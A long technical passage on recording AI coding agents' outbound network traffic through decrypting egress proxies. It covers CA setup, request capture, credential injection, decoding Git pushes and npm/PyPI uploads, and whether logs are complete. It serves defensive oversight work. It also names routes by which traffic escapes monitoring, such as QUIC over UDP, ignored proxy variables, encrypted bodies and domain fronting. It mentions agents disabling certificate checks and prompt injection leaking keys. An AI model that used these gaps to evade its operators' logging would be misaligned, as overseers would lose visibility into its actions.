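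Tracekit Box allows a non-TLS tunnel only if the operator has listed the host and port. It records the tunnel as `tcp://host:port` because it decides whether to allow the connection before any data flows that would reveal the protocol. An operator who wants readable pushes can block SSH and configure Git to rewrite SSH addresses as HTTPS ones, provided the agent has an HTTPS token.

HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, runs over QUIC, which uses UDP packets instead of a TCP connection. QUIC includes the TLS 1.3 handshake, so a recorder again cannot read the certificate or requests. The first packets are also encrypted, but with a key that anyone can derive from the packet headers, so a recorder can still extract the server name if its software supports QUIC and the client did not use ECH. The recorder usually cannot see the connection close and must infer it from a period of silence.

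The larger problem is that an ordinary CONNECT proxy carries only TCP, so QUIC traffic bypasses it wherever the network lets UDP out. Blocking UDP is a simple fix, because most HTTP/3 clients then fall back to an older version of HTTP over TCP, which the proxy can handle. Docker's sandboxes block UDP, and Tracekit Box gives its virtual machines no network card to send it from.

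## Request capture: proxies that decrypt and record content

An operator can have the egress proxy terminate TLS to read the requests of any program the agent runs, including scripts it has just written. The proxy acts as the server towards the client and as the client towards the server, so it has every request and response in decrypted form and can store them. Engineers call this arrangement a man in the middle (MITM), after an attack that works the same way, and some products use the abbreviation in their settings.

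### From CONNECT to the recorded response

Before the session starts, the operator creates a certificate authority (CA) for the sandbox. A CA is a key pair whose owner signs certificates for other keys. A client normally accepts a server's certificate only if a CA on the client's own list stands behind it. The operator adds the new CA's certificate to the lists inside the sandbox and keeps its private key outside. In step B of the example session, a script's second attempt to post an issue then goes as follows:

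1. The script's HTTP library sends `CONNECT tracker.example:443` to the proxy, which checks the host against its rules. The proxy can log the time, the host, the port and its decision.
2. The proxy answers 200. Instead of passing bytes on, it replies to the client's TLS hello itself, with a certificate for `tracker.example` that it has just made and signed with the sandbox's CA. It can log the server name in the hello and flag a name that differs from the one in the CONNECT request.
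3. The library checks the certificate. If the sandbox's CA is not on its list, it closes the connection without sending a request. The proxy can log the library's error message, because it is now one of the two ends of the connection.
4. The library sends the request and the proxy decrypts it. The proxy can log the method, path, headers and body, including the title and text of the issue. It can also change or refuse the request.
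5. The proxy opens a second TLS connection, to the tracker, and checks the tracker's real certificate. It can log the address it reached and that certificate. The script never receives the real certificate, so it depends on the proxy to check it properly.
6. The proxy forwards the request and receives the response. It can log the status, headers and body before passing them to the script.

The two connections can fail separately, and what the log shows for the first attempt in step B depends on which one failed. If the tracker responded but the script's connection to the proxy broke, the log has the tracker's 201 (created), so the operator knows that the retry probably made a duplicate. If the tracker's response never reached the proxy, the log has only the request, and the operator still has to check the tracker.

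Some designs don't use CONNECT. Tuist's *The network is the open side of the sandbox* describes Condukt, software for running agents, in which firewall rules redirect all outgoing connections on ports 80 and 443 to a proxy beside the agent's container, including those from programs that ignore proxy settings. Such a proxy usually has to get the host from the server name in the client's TLS hello, which Encrypted Client Hello can hide. Tuist also had to support HTTP/2, which lets several requests share one connection at the same time, because modern clients request it.

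### Making clients accept the certificate

Programs on one machine don't all use the same list of CAs. Many read the location of a list from an environment variable, and the name of the variable depends on the language or program:

| Setting | Program that reads it | Effect on the usual list | Step in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `CURL_CA_BUNDLE` | `curl` | Replaces it | A |
| `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` | Python's requests library | Replaces it | B and E, if the scripts use requests |
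| `SSL_CERT_FILE` | OpenSSL and Python's `ssl` module | Replaces it | B and E, if they use the standard library |
| `GIT_SSL_CAINFO` | `git` | Replaces it | C |
| `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` | Node, and so `npm` | Adds to it | D |

If an operator forgets one setting, the programs that depend on it break. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* documents the proxy for Hermes Agent, which can run its commands in a Docker container. Hermes sets all of these variables except `GIT_SSL_CAINFO`, so a `git push` might fail there with a certificate error even if the operator had permitted the code-hosting service.

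Replacing the list also means that a program that bypasses the proxy rejects the server's real certificate, because the public CAs are no longer on its list. Node keeps the public CAs, so its direct connections would still succeed. Hermes therefore also sets an option that makes Node use the same list as OpenSSL. Nous Research warns that code can still supply its own list.

Condukt also mounts a new system-wide CA list at the two paths where most Linux software looks. The list contains the public CAs that Mozilla publishes plus the sandbox's own, and it covers programs that ignore the variables, such as many written in Go. It doesn't cover Java, which stores its list in a different format, so the operator has to prepare the container image by hand.

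A missing setting can also make the agent's code insecure. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, simedw describes a proxy that the company V7 uses in production, and warns that an agent faced with a certificate error may turn off checking with `verify=False`. The request still goes through the proxy, so the log is complete. But the agent may leave that line in the code it delivers, which then runs without certificate checks outside the sandbox.

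### 46 requests instead of six lines

The example session left six lines in the connection log. With request capture it leaves 46 entries, one for each request. Five of them might look like this, with invented paths and sizes, and with the line number from the connection log in the second column:

```
#   line  time      request                         body  response
1   1     10:02:11  GET   status.example/              0  200
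2   2     10:04:40  POST  tracker.example/issues   1,200  none
3   3     10:05:12  POST  tracker.example/issues   1,200  201
18  6     10:15:13  GET   api.example/tasks/311        0  200
19  6     10:15:14  PATCH api.example/tasks/311      600  200
```

Line 6 of the connection log could have been 40 reads or one large upload. The capture has 40 entries for that connection, and the operator can pick out the three API requests that were meant to change something. Entries 2 and 3 are likely a retry, and identical stored bodies would confirm it. The detailed meaning of the entries for a push, a package upload or an API call depends on the service.

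The number of entries may not equal the number of requests. A proxy that also logs CONNECT requests would write 52 entries for this session, and more if it had refused any connections.

The security tool AgentBouncer intercepts the system calls (requests to the operating system) made by an agent's commands, and a language model allows or refuses those that no fixed rule or earlier decision covers. Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that, at the level of system calls, installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to some address on port 443. Their tool therefore permits connections only to the machine itself and to a proxy built on mitmproxy, an open-source program for reading HTTPS traffic. The proxy passes on the method, URL and body of each web request for a decision. For other TCP traffic, the model gets only the host and port.

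AgentBouncer cut the success rate of 340 attacks from 99.41% to 10.59% and added 47 seconds per task. These figures include attacks on local files and processes, so they don't measure the value of reading requests. But the argument about port 443 applies to logging traffic as much as to deciding whether to allow it.

### What current proxies write down

A proxy may log much less than it reads. Docker's earlier proxy, for example, decrypted HTTPS but logged only totals per host.

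Cloudflare runs sandboxes for its customers' agents. Its *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) introduced outbound Workers, short programs that a customer writes to handle each request from a sandbox. They run outside the sandbox, on the same machine. A separate process on that machine makes a new CA for each sandbox, issues certificates for the server names in clients' TLS hellos, and passes the decrypted requests to the customer's program. According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*, the CA's private key never leaves that process.

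The program can log a request, change it, refuse it or answer it, so the customer largely decides what the log contains. Sample code in Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* refuses every method except GET and logs only the refusals. This suits an agent that should never write. If a customer allowed POST but left the logging line where it was, the log would include refused writes and omit successful ones. Cloudflare says its dashboard also shows outbound requests, but the customer has to add code to keep the bodies.

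A proxy can answer a request itself, so a 200 in the log doesn't prove that the named host received anything. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the sandbox requests `my.kv`, and the proxy replies from a storage service without contacting any site of that name. V7's proxy answers some of Claude Code's start-up requests with its own 404, because an unexpected response made the agent hang. A useful log therefore records whether the server or the proxy produced each response.

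Hermes Agent uses iron-proxy, which runs on the host machine. It writes a line to `iron-proxy.log` when it opens a tunnel to a permitted host, replaces a credential or refuses a destination. A second file, `audit.log`, is empty. Nous Research created it for a future version and warns users not to rely on it yet, but an investigator could mistake the empty file for proof that the agent sent no requests. The default list of permitted hosts contains only language model providers, so iron-proxy would refuse all five hosts in the example session until the operator added them.

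Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs local commands without network access by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional proxy that limits commands to permitted hosts, and OpenAI's *Permissions* gives the format of the rules. Neither mentions decryption, but the README of the *network proxy* does. In "limited" mode, the proxy accepts only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. It must decrypt HTTPS traffic to check the method, so it blocks HTTPS connections when decryption is off. OpenAI added decryption to *codex-network-proxy* (2026) in February and left it off by default.

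Codex can also apply rules called hooks to decrypted requests without logging the requests' content. A hook can match the method, path, query and headers, but not the body. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, reports that the proxy emits an event for each policy decision, so an operator can see what Codex allowed or refused. The event types that OpenAI describes for its optional telemetry include prompts, approvals and tool results, but none is a stored copy of what a command sent to a server.

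### Credentials added at the proxy

Several of these proxies are mainly meant to keep passwords and access tokens away from the agent, and logging is secondary. Hostile instructions in a web page or an issue can lead an agent to print its environment variables and send the keys to a stranger. If the sandbox holds only a placeholder, as with Claude Code's experimental setting, the agent has no real key to leak.

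Hermes gives the sandbox a separate placeholder for each provider, which iron-proxy replaces with the real key when it appears in a request. Cloudflare's customers can omit the placeholder, because their programs add the login header to the request. Codex can do something similar with a hook. *Codex CLI MITM Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example in which the proxy removes any `Authorization` header from requests to one organisation's GitHub repositories and adds one with a token meant for automated builds.

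The proxy then handles two versions of every request, and the log should state which one it contains. The version from the sandbox is safer to store because its login header has no working key, but it doesn't identify the account the server will attribute the request to. In Vaughan's example, the agent might have sent a developer's personal token, which the proxy replaced. A reader of the sandbox's version would attribute a change to that developer, while GitHub's history would list it under the owner of the build token. The proxy can prevent this by logging the name of the credential it used, without its value.

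If many sessions share one key, the remote system's history doesn't show which session made each change either. V7's proxy avoids this problem in its own records by giving each run a short-lived token that identifies the customer, which the client sends with every CONNECT request. Cloudflare's programs receive an identifier for the sandbox and can use it to pick a different key for each sandbox. This could also separate the sessions in the remote history, if the service records which key was used for each change.

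Injection doesn't work for every login. Amazon's cloud services expect the client to sign each request, including its content, with a secret key. A proxy cannot produce a valid signature by replacing a placeholder in a header, so the key stays in the sandbox. Nous Research notes that most developers' laptops have such keys because other tools use them. Hermes warns about them but starts anyway.

A log of full request and response bodies can also contain secrets. A login request may include a password in its body, and the response may include a new token that works without the proxy.

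### Costs and replies

A program that pins its server's certificate rejects a decrypting proxy's certificate even if the operator has configured every list correctly. Some servers, mostly inside companies, ask for a client certificate, and the client proves its identity by signing part of the TLS handshake with the matching private key. The proxy has its own handshake with the server and lacks that key, so the login fails. The operator can give the proxy the key, which is another form of credential injection, or let the connection through undecrypted and log only a connection line.

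A larger drawback is that the proxy becomes a valuable target, because it holds the CA's private key, the real credentials and a log of everything the agent sent. Nous Research says that an attacker running as the same user could read the real keys from iron-proxy's memory. But operators without such a proxy often put the same keys in every sandbox, where the agent itself could read them, and one well-guarded program is easier to protect than many sandboxes that run unknown code.

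Hermes creates a CA that is valid for ten years and must be replaced manually. An attacker who stole its key and could redirect traffic would be able to impersonate any site to every sandbox that trusted the CA. A key stolen from Cloudflare's process would work against only one sandbox, for as long as that sandbox existed.

A proxy that reads traffic can also disturb it. Model providers often send a response piece by piece over a long-lived connection. V7 found that when the provider's side died partway through, the proxy closed the connection and the agent's software waited forever. Its engineers changed the proxy to insert an error message into the stream when this happens. They also made it test its connections regularly, because Linux by default takes about two hours to notice a dead one. If a request in such a log has no response, the proxy itself may be the cause.

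Request and response bodies take up far more space than connection log lines, especially in a session that installs software. To record outbound effects, the operator can usually drop download bodies and keep write requests and their responses. The largest remaining item would be the package upload in step D, at about 212,000 bytes.

The log can also keep a hash of a body instead of the body itself. A hash is a short value computed from data, and two different pieces of data almost never have the same one. For the new issue in step B, the choices compare as follows:

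| The log keeps | Can the operator read the issue? | Can the operator match it to the tracker's copy? | What a thief learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | Yes | Yes | Everything in it |
| Redacted body | Apart from the removed passages | Only by redacting the tracker's copy in the same way | Whatever the redaction missed |
| Hash of the title and text | No | Yes, if the tracker stored them unchanged | Nothing, unless the text is short enough to guess |
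| Length | No | Only to rule out a match | Very little |

The proxy has to hash the right piece of data. A hash of the whole request is hard to use because the operator would have to rebuild the request exactly, down to the order of its fields. Similarly, the package upload in step D wraps the file in other data, so a hash of the whole upload won't match a hash of the file.

Redaction, which means removing sensitive passages before storage, can miss secrets. A program that searches for known patterns leaves some in. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agent runs and lists what its scanner misses, including passwords, common types of login token, several cloud providers' keys and most personal data. Redaction can also remove evidence the operator needs. If an agent pasted a password into a public issue, the operator needs to know which password to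 change, but the redacted log doesn't contain it.

The proxy can replace each secret in its log with a keyed hash, which is computed using a key kept elsewhere. The operator can then hash the company's passwords with the same key to find the one that leaked, while a thief with only the log cannot test guesses. This works only for secrets that the scanner recognises. By default, NovaFabric keeps some tool results only as hashes, which it computes after redaction, so a hash will not match the original text if the scanner removed anything.

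An operator can also limit what the proxy decrypts. Cloudflare, for example, lets customers intercept only chosen host names or address ranges. In the example session, the operator might decrypt traffic to the tracker, the code host, the registry and the API, and tunnel traffic to the status page. When an agent runs on an employee's laptop, the same approach can keep the contents of that person's banking or medical traffic out of the log. However, the log records only a connection line for each tunnelled host, so it would not show a POST to the status page. The proxy also cannot detect domain fronting on connections it tunnels.

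### Recording without interception

NovaFabric's developers have permanently rejected TLS interception, according to Seyedkazemi Ardebili's report. Instead, the operator changes a client library's base URL, the address where the library looks for a service, to the address of NovaFabric's recording proxy. The library then sends its requests directly to the proxy, which forwards them to the real service over an ordinary TLS connection. NovaFabric can also insert recording code into a Python program to read requests made through four common HTTP libraries before TLS encrypts them.

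With this approach, the operator doesn't need a CA for the sandbox, so there is no private key that a thief could use to impersonate any website. No program has to accept a substitute certificate, and the proxy reads only the traffic that someone deliberately sent to it. Recording inside the program also provides information that a proxy lacks. A library may make several HTTP attempts for one call because of retries and redirects, and NovaFabric labels those attempts as parts of a single call. In step B, these labels could show that the library had repeated the request by itself, if that was the cause.

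The privacy risk comes from storing content, so it remains however the recorder obtained that content. NovaFabric stores the full text of language model requests and responses at every setting, and the report advises operators to treat it as a system that stores prompts.

This approach misses too many requests from arbitrary shell commands. In step A, the agent gave `curl` a full address, so no base URL applied, and the recording code works only inside Python. Steps B and E use Python scripts, but NovaFabric would miss their requests if they used Python's built-in `urllib`, which is not one of the four libraries. The operator could point `git` and `npm` at a recording proxy through their own settings, one service at a time. However, the operator would have to know in advance which services the agent will use, and a command that includes a full address ignores the setting.

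If the operator blocked every other route out of the sandbox, a command with a full address would fail instead of sending its request unrecorded, and the operator could add the missing service and run the command again. That is workable for an agent that always uses the same few services. A coding agent that installs unfamiliar tools and follows links in documentation would fail constantly, so a proxy that terminates TLS is the more practical way to record the content of its requests.

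## What a captured push, package upload or API call shows

A proxy that terminates TLS stores requests and responses as bytes. An operator has to decode them by the rules of the service that received them to learn, for example, that the branch `fix-login` moved from commit P to commit Q. The receipt in the response shows what the server did with a write request.

Recorders often add their own encoding. For example, devsandbox, a sandbox for coding agents, has a decrypting proxy that writes one entry per request. According to devsandbox's *Proxy Mode*, each entry has the time, method, URL, headers, bodies, status and duration. The proxy stores the bodies in base64, which represents any bytes as ordinary text characters, so a search of the entries for `fix-login` will find no match in a body even if the agent pushed to that branch.

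### A push to a branch

Git stores a project as a series of commits, each a saved version of its files. A commit's identifier is a hash of its contents, its description and the identifiers of the commits it builds on. A branch is a name that refers to one commit and can be moved to another.

The push in step C of the example session takes two requests, and Git's manual describes both. The first is a GET for `info/refs?service=git-receive-pack` under the repository's address. The server replies with a list of its branches and tags and the commit each one refers to. This request changes nothing, and a push with nothing new to send ends there.

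The second request is a POST to `git-receive-pack`. Its body starts with one line for each branch the client wants to change, with the old commit, the new commit and the branch's name. If the old commit is all zeros, the client is creating the branch, and if the new one is all zeros, it is deleting it. A packfile follows, which is a compressed bundle of the commits and files that the server needs. Decoded, with invented and shortened identifiers, the request and its response look like this:

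```
POST git.example/acme/shop.git/git-receive-pack

request body    3f9c1e  a81b07  refs/heads/fix-login
                packfile
HTTP status     200
response body   unpack ok
                ok refs/heads/fix-login
```

The old commit in the request doesn't by itself prove where the branch pointed, because the client supplies it, normally by copying it from the server's reply to the first request. But according to Git's description of the push protocol, the server unpacks the objects, confirms that the branch still refers to the old commit, runs any hooks (checks that the repository's owner has installed), and only then moves the branch. The line `ok refs/heads/fix-login` therefore confirms that `fix-login` moved from `3f9c1e` to `a81b07`.

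The HTTP status of a push doesn't show which branches moved, because the server reports each branch's result in the response body. In the manual's example, a client asks to move two branches in one push, and the server moves `debug` but refuses to move `master`. The reason it gives is `non-fast-forward`, which means that the new commit doesn't build on the old one and the move would drop commits from the branch. A client can avoid such mixed results by requesting an atomic push, in which the server moves all the branches or none.

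A refused push normally returns HTTP status 200, because the web server succeeded in running Git and returning its report. *t5541 http push smart* (Buchacher, 2008), from Git's own test suite, installs a hook that refuses every update, pushes a branch named `dev2` and checks that the client prints "hook declined". An older edition of the test then compared the web server's log with an expected list, which included four POST requests to `git-receive-pack`, all with status 200. These were for an ordinary push, the creation of a branch, the deletion of a branch and the refused push. The current edition checks the log only after a successful push.

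An operator who counts POST requests with status 200 would therefore count the refused push as a change. The `--errors` option in devsandbox would omit the refused push, because it lists only requests with a status of 400 or above.

A program that reads these reports has to handle three details of the protocol. The server sends a report only if the client asks for one, as `git` does when the server offers it. The report may arrive inside numbered packets, mixed with progress messages, so the program has to extract it first. A hook on the server can also make a push change a different branch from the one the client named. In the newer report format, Git then adds lines after the `ok` line that give the real name and commits, so a program that reads only the `ok` line would record the wrong branch.

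In another of Buchacher's tests, the server returns no result for a tag the client tried to create. The client prints "remote failed to report status", and the test has to check the server's repository to confirm that the tag isn't there. A capture of such a push doesn't show whether the tag was created, just as the capture of the unanswered first attempt in step B doesn't show its outcome.

The packfile holds the content of the push, but an operator usually needs a copy of the repository to read it, because the client may send a "thin" pack, which stores some files as differences from versions the server already has. With a copy that includes those versions, Git can rebuild the files and recompute the commit's hash. If the hash is `a81b07`, the operator has exactly what the agent pushed.

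If the server already has every commit, for example because the agent pushed them earlier to another branch, the client sends an empty pack, which can be as small as 32 bytes. An agent can therefore move `main` to the commit on `fix-login` with a very short request. A request that only deletes branches has no pack. In both cases, only the line at the top of the body shows what the agent asked for.

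A captured push doesn't prove who wrote the commits, because the client chooses the author's name in each one. The login header identifies the account, but the proxy may have replaced that header. Git's signed pushes provide stronger evidence. The client adds a certificate that lists the branch changes, the repository's URL and a value supplied by the server, and the person pushing signs it.

### A package upload

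`npm publish`, the command in step D, sends a PUT request to the registry at an address that ends in the package's name. npm's format has no official specification, as GitHub's *Packages* (2021) acknowledges in a correction to a notice about the company's own npm registry. The fields are nevertheless well known, because other registries have to accept the same uploads. For step D, the main ones would be roughly these, with an invented package name:

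```
PUT registry.example/shop-tools

name           shop-tools
dist-tags      latest: 1.4.2
versions       1.4.2: description, dependencies, integrity (a SHA-512 hash)
_attachments   shop-tools-1.4.2.tgz: the file as base64 text, and its length
```

*Interface*, in the documentation for the open-source registry Verdaccio, confirms that `_attachments` carries the package file as a string. The string is base64-encoded, which takes four characters for every three bytes, so a request of about 212,000 bytes contains a file of less than 160,000 bytes. An operator can check the upload by decoding the string, computing the SHA-512 hash of the resulting file and comparing it with the `integrity` value in the same request.

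An operator should identify a captured upload by the package's name, version and hash. npm's *new pgp machinery*, an older post, explains that the name and version together uniquely identify a published package. The hash ties them to a particular file. npm's *about registry signatures* describes the registry's signature as covering all three in one string, so anyone can later check that the file on offer is the one the agent uploaded. The publication time is less dependable, so an operator should keep the time from the capture. GitHub announced in a notice that its registry had stopped returning the publication time for performance reasons, though the company still had the data and intended to restore it.

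The same method and address can also serve other purposes. packagecloud's *npm registry internals* says that `npm deprecate`, which adds a warning to a package, also sends the package's metadata in a PUT request. According to Verdaccio, `npm star`, which marks a package as a favourite, sends a request whose `_attachments` field is empty. In a log of only the method and path, either could look like a new release, so the recorder also has to check for an attached file.

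A single publication can also change more than the list of versions. The `dist-tags` field makes 1.4.2 the `latest` version, which people get when they install the package without choosing a version. Publishing can also change who has access to the package. According to the manual for version 9 of npm, if the command specifies "public" or "restricted", the registry applies that setting to the existing package. If the agent published version 1.4.2 of a private package as public, strangers could read the earlier versions too. An operator who noted only "published 1.4.2" would miss this more serious effect.

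PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, accepts uploads at a separate host, `upload.pypi.org`, so a large upload to that host is strong evidence of an attempted publication even if the operator has only a connection log. Every upload goes to the same URL, so the operator has to read the request's body to identify the package. According to PyPI's *Upload API*, the body is a web form whose fields include the package's name and version, the file, its type and at least one hash. Twine, the usual upload tool, has dropped the weak MD5 hash and sends SHA-256 and BLAKE2 hashes.

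Each PyPI request uploads one file, and the first file of a new version creates the release. A release with a source archive and three builds for different systems therefore takes four requests, and if the third fails, the release already exists with two files. *PEP 694* (Warsaw, Stufft and Durbin, 2022) criticizes this interface for reporting success or failure only through the HTTP status, and proposes a replacement. In the proposed design, a client would upload all the files to a private stage and publish them together with one request. The server could accept that request, process it later and then report `published` or `error`, so a recorder would also have to keep the later status check. The proposal was still a draft after a round of discussion in July 2026.

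A field in the request doesn't prove that the registry stored it. PyPI silently ignores misspelled fields, such as `Description-Content-Type` with its capitals and hyphens. The request may also lack a hash, as in an upload to GitLab's own PyPI-style registry described in *Docs feedback*, an issue on GitLab's tracker. The registry accepted the file but stored no hash, and later attempts to download it failed. A recorder that computes the hash itself would still have an identifier for that file.

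### API calls and the HTTP method

In step E, the HTTP method was enough to separate the 3 writes from the 37 reads. The HTTP standard defines GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE as safe, meaning that the client is only asking to read. It does not define POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE as safe.

A server can still make a change in response to a safe request. Fielding and colleagues discuss websites that put an action in the address, such as `page?do=delete`. The standard requires the site's owner to disable such actions for safe methods, because otherwise any program that follows links automatically will trigger them. A coding agent that opens the links in an issue might confirm a subscription or approve a request this way, and the capture would contain a GET with status 200. An operator can search for GET requests with words such as `delete` or `approve` in the address, but the search would miss a link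 that contains only a random code.

Git also uses POST for reading. When an agent clones a repository over HTTPS, Git sends a POST to `git-upload-pack` with a list of the commits it wants, and the server returns them. Cloudflare's sample program that refuses every method except GET would therefore block clones over HTTPS as well as pushes. A recorder that counts every POST as a write would report each clone as a change. It can avoid this by checking whether the path ends in `git-upload-pack` or in `git-receive-pack`, which handles pushes.

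With GraphQL, a query language for APIs, a client usually sends all its requests as POST to one address, so the path doesn't show what a request does. The body is JSON (a common text format for structured data) with a field named `query`, whose text starts with the word `mutation` if the client wants a change. Because the field is named `query` even for writes, a recorder that relies on the field name would misread every write as a read. The body can also contain several operations, with another field naming the one to run. Some clients send only a hash of text already stored on the server, and then the operator needs the service's list of stored operations to learn what the agent did.

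As with a Git push, status 200 doesn't prove that a GraphQL request fully succeeded. The response can contain a list named `errors`, and if one mutation asked for two changes, the first may have succeeded and the second failed.

One request to a batch endpoint can make many changes, so the number of captured requests doesn't show the number of changes. Elasticsearch, a search database, accepts many operations in one POST to `_bulk` and returns 200 with a separate result for each. If the script in step E had used an endpoint like this to delete 500 records, the capture would have only one entry. To find out how many records were deleted, the operator would have to count the lines in the request body and match each to its result.

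Ordinary web forms can send only GET and POST requests, so a form that deletes something usually uses POST. Some web frameworks add a hidden field such as `_method=delete` to mark the request as a deletion. The response to a form is meant for a person, and often redirects the browser to another page. If the submitted form has a mistake, the server may return status 200 with an error message in the page, so the operator may have to read the page to find out whether the server made the change.

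Since no single rule covers these cases, the operator can write one for each service the agent uses regularly, combining the method, the path and, where necessary, a field in the body. For other services, it is safer to treat any request other than GET, HEAD or OPTIONS as a possible write, because checking a harmless request takes only a few minutes and a missed write may never be noticed.

Once the operator has found a write, the requests around it can show what it changed. In the capture of step E, the script read task 311 and one second later sent a 600-byte PATCH request to the same address. The response to the read contains the task's earlier state, and the PATCH request contains the new values. From these the operator can conclude, for example, that the status of task 311 changed from open to closed, provided nobody else changed the task in between.

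HTTP can remove this doubt if the server labels each version of a record with an ETag and the client sends that label back in an `If-Match` header. The server then applies the change only if the label still matches, and otherwise returns 412. The label works like the old commit in a push, but the script's author has to have included it.

The confirmation an API call returns depends on the service. A server that creates something normally returns a 201, often with the new record in the body and its address in a `Location` header. The operator would find the issue number from the second attempt in step B there. The number identifies the issue better than the title does, because a duplicate issue has the same title. A successful change may return the updated record or only a 204, a response with no content.

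The capture can also contain information that the agent's session history lacks. If a script never prints the response, the issue number is missing from the history, but the proxy has stored it.

### Evidence by type of command

The table compares the connection log with the capture for the four steps that changed something on another machine.

| Command | Connection log | Captured request | Receipt | Identifier to keep | Still unknown |
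|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: new issue, sent twice | Two connections to the tracker, 2,900 bytes sent on each | POST with the title and text, twice | 201 and the issue's number for the second attempt, nothing for the first | Issue number, and a hash of the title and text | Whether the first attempt created an issue, and who received a notification |
| C: `git push` | 48,700 bytes sent to the code host | Old commit, new commit, branch and packfile | `ok` followed by the branch's name | Repository, branch and both commits | Whether the push started a build |
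| D: `npm publish` | 212,400 bytes sent to the registry | Name, version, tag, file and hash | A status code | Name, version and the file's hash | Who has installed the package |
| E: API script | One connection, 38,600 bytes sent | Method, path and body of each of the 40 calls | A status code, often with the changed record | Address of each changed record, and its ETag if it has one | What else the service did in response |

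The receipts describe each change as it stood when the server responded, so they don't show whether someone has since moved the branch again or edited the issue.

### Deployments, emails and encrypted bodies

The last column of the table is hardest to fill when the service passes the change on to another system. Suppose the agent in step C had pushed to `main`, and the code host deploys every new commit on `main` to a production server. Neither the capture nor the connection log would have an entry for that server.

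A captured push can show that a deployment was likely to start, but not that it ran. GitHub, for example, reads build instructions from files under `.github/workflows` in the repository. An operator who has the new commit can read those files and find that a push to `main` starts a deployment, an instruction the agent may have added in the same push. But some conditions, such as a rule that a person must approve each deployment, exist only in the service's settings. To find out whether the deployment ran, the operator can search the build system for the new commit's identifier, since build systems usually record which commit they built.

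A push can also include options, short texts that Git passes to the server's hooks. GitLab uses them for instructions such as skipping the build or opening a merge request (a proposal to combine one branch with another). The options are in the captured request, but the `ok` line in the response confirms only the branch update. If the push also opened a merge request, the operator may find its address in the progress messages or may have to look on GitLab.

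Email raises a similar problem. If one of the writes in step E called a mail service, the request would contain the recipients, subject and text. The service would probably answer 202 with an identifier for the message. In the HTTP standard, 202 means that the server has accepted a request but not finished processing it, and HTTP has no way to send the final result later. The capture therefore shows that the agent asked the service to send the email, but the operator has to use the identifier to check with the service whether it was delivered.

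Many emails have no separate request in the capture. When the agent opens an issue in step B, the tracker may email everyone who follows the project. The request contains the issue's title and text, and the response contains the issue number, but neither lists the people notified. The same request could trigger no emails on a new project and thousands on a popular one. Only the tracker's operator can say how many emails it sent.

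The proxy also can't read a body that the client encrypted before sending. If a command encrypts an archive with someone's public key and uploads it, the proxy removes the TLS encryption and finds more encrypted data underneath. The operator can still record the destination, size and hash, and can later prove that a file on the remote system is the one the agent sent. If a backup program encrypted the data with a password stored in the sandbox, the operator may be able to decrypt the copy. If the command used a stranger's public key, the operator can't decrypt it, and the only remaining evidence is the command's text and whatever files are still on the agent's disk.

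Encryption also hides secrets from scanners that check outgoing requests. devsandbox can block a request if its body, headers or URL contain a particular password or match a pattern, but it won't recognize an encrypted password. Compression can hide secrets too. A packfile is compressed, and an npm package is a compressed file in base64, so a scanner that doesn't unpack them will miss a password in a pushed commit or a published file. The operator can add a step to unpack these formats, but the practical way to handle encrypted bodies is to refuse them unless they are going to a host that needs them, such as a backup service.

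## Coverage: whether the record is complete

A captured request is strong evidence that one of the agent's commands sent it, but a missing request is harder to interpret. If the capture of the example session has no second upload to `registry.example`, either no command made one or the upload left by a route the proxy doesn't cover.

Coverage is the share of outbound traffic that reaches the recorder. A recorder can't measure its own coverage, because its log has no trace of the traffic it missed. The operator needs a second measurement, such as flow records from the virtual machine's network card, and has to decide what to count, such as bytes or write requests. The six connections in the example session sent 306,400 bytes. Suppose another command deleted an issue with a 900-byte request that bypassed the proxy. Coverage would be 99.7% by bytes, but the log would have only seven of the eight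 write requests. Comparing the proxy's byte total with the network card's wouldn't reveal the deletion, because packet headers alone make the totals differ by more than 900 bytes.

Comparing destinations works better. If all traffic should go to a proxy on another machine, the flow records should list only the proxy's address, and any other address indicates traffic missing from the proxy's log.

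A log can be incomplete even with full coverage. The recorder may receive a request without writing it down, or someone may delete the entry later. An operator therefore has to check the routing, the logging settings and the stored log before treating a missing entry as evidence that no request was made, because a fault in any of them leaves the same gap.

### Voluntary and forced routing

The simplest way to send traffic to a proxy is to put its address in the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`. But a program can ignore these variables, and a script can clear them. `curl`, `git`, `npm` and Python's common HTTP libraries read them, so the example session would probably leave a full log. If the agent had written step E in JavaScript with Node's built-in `fetch`, which ignores the variables by default, all 40 calls would be missing from the log.

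This approach takes work. *WAREX* (2025), a system for testing how web agents cope with network faults, set the variables for agents written in Python but needed a separate setting for agents that controlled a browser through the Playwright library. It also tried firewall rules that send all of the machine's traffic through the proxy, much as Condukt's do for web traffic.

With forced routing, the operator blocks every outbound route except the proxy, as Joos and Pradel do in AgentBouncer. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents under strict security settings, uses a firewall rule for the agent's user account. The rule rejects traffic that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from programs that the agent's commands start.

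Coder, which provides remote development environments, offers two forms of forced routing. According to Coder's *Agent Firewall*, the default gives the agent a separate network inside Linux and redirects its web traffic to the proxy, so it works with any application. The alternative uses Landlock, a Linux security feature that needs no special privileges. Programs that ignore the proxy settings can then connect only to outside servers that use the same port number as the proxy, because Landlock's rules list ports and not addresses. Landlock also doesn't control UDP, and Coder was still working on UDP control for the default form.

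These arrangements differ in what the operator can conclude from an empty log:

| How traffic reaches the proxy | A program that ignores proxy settings | What an empty log supports |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables only | Connects directly and leaves no entry | Nothing |
| Variables, with other routes blocked | Fails to connect | No traffic left by the blocked routes |
| Firewall rules that redirect traffic | Goes through the proxy anyway | No traffic of the redirected kinds left |
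| No network card | Fails to connect | Nothing left except over the links that the host provides |

With voluntary routing, an operator would find an empty log after an idle session, but also after a session in which a program ignored the proxy variables and uploaded a whole repository. Any entries in the log are still good evidence of what they record. With forced routing, an empty log is evidence that the agent's commands reached nothing outside, as long as the recorder was working.

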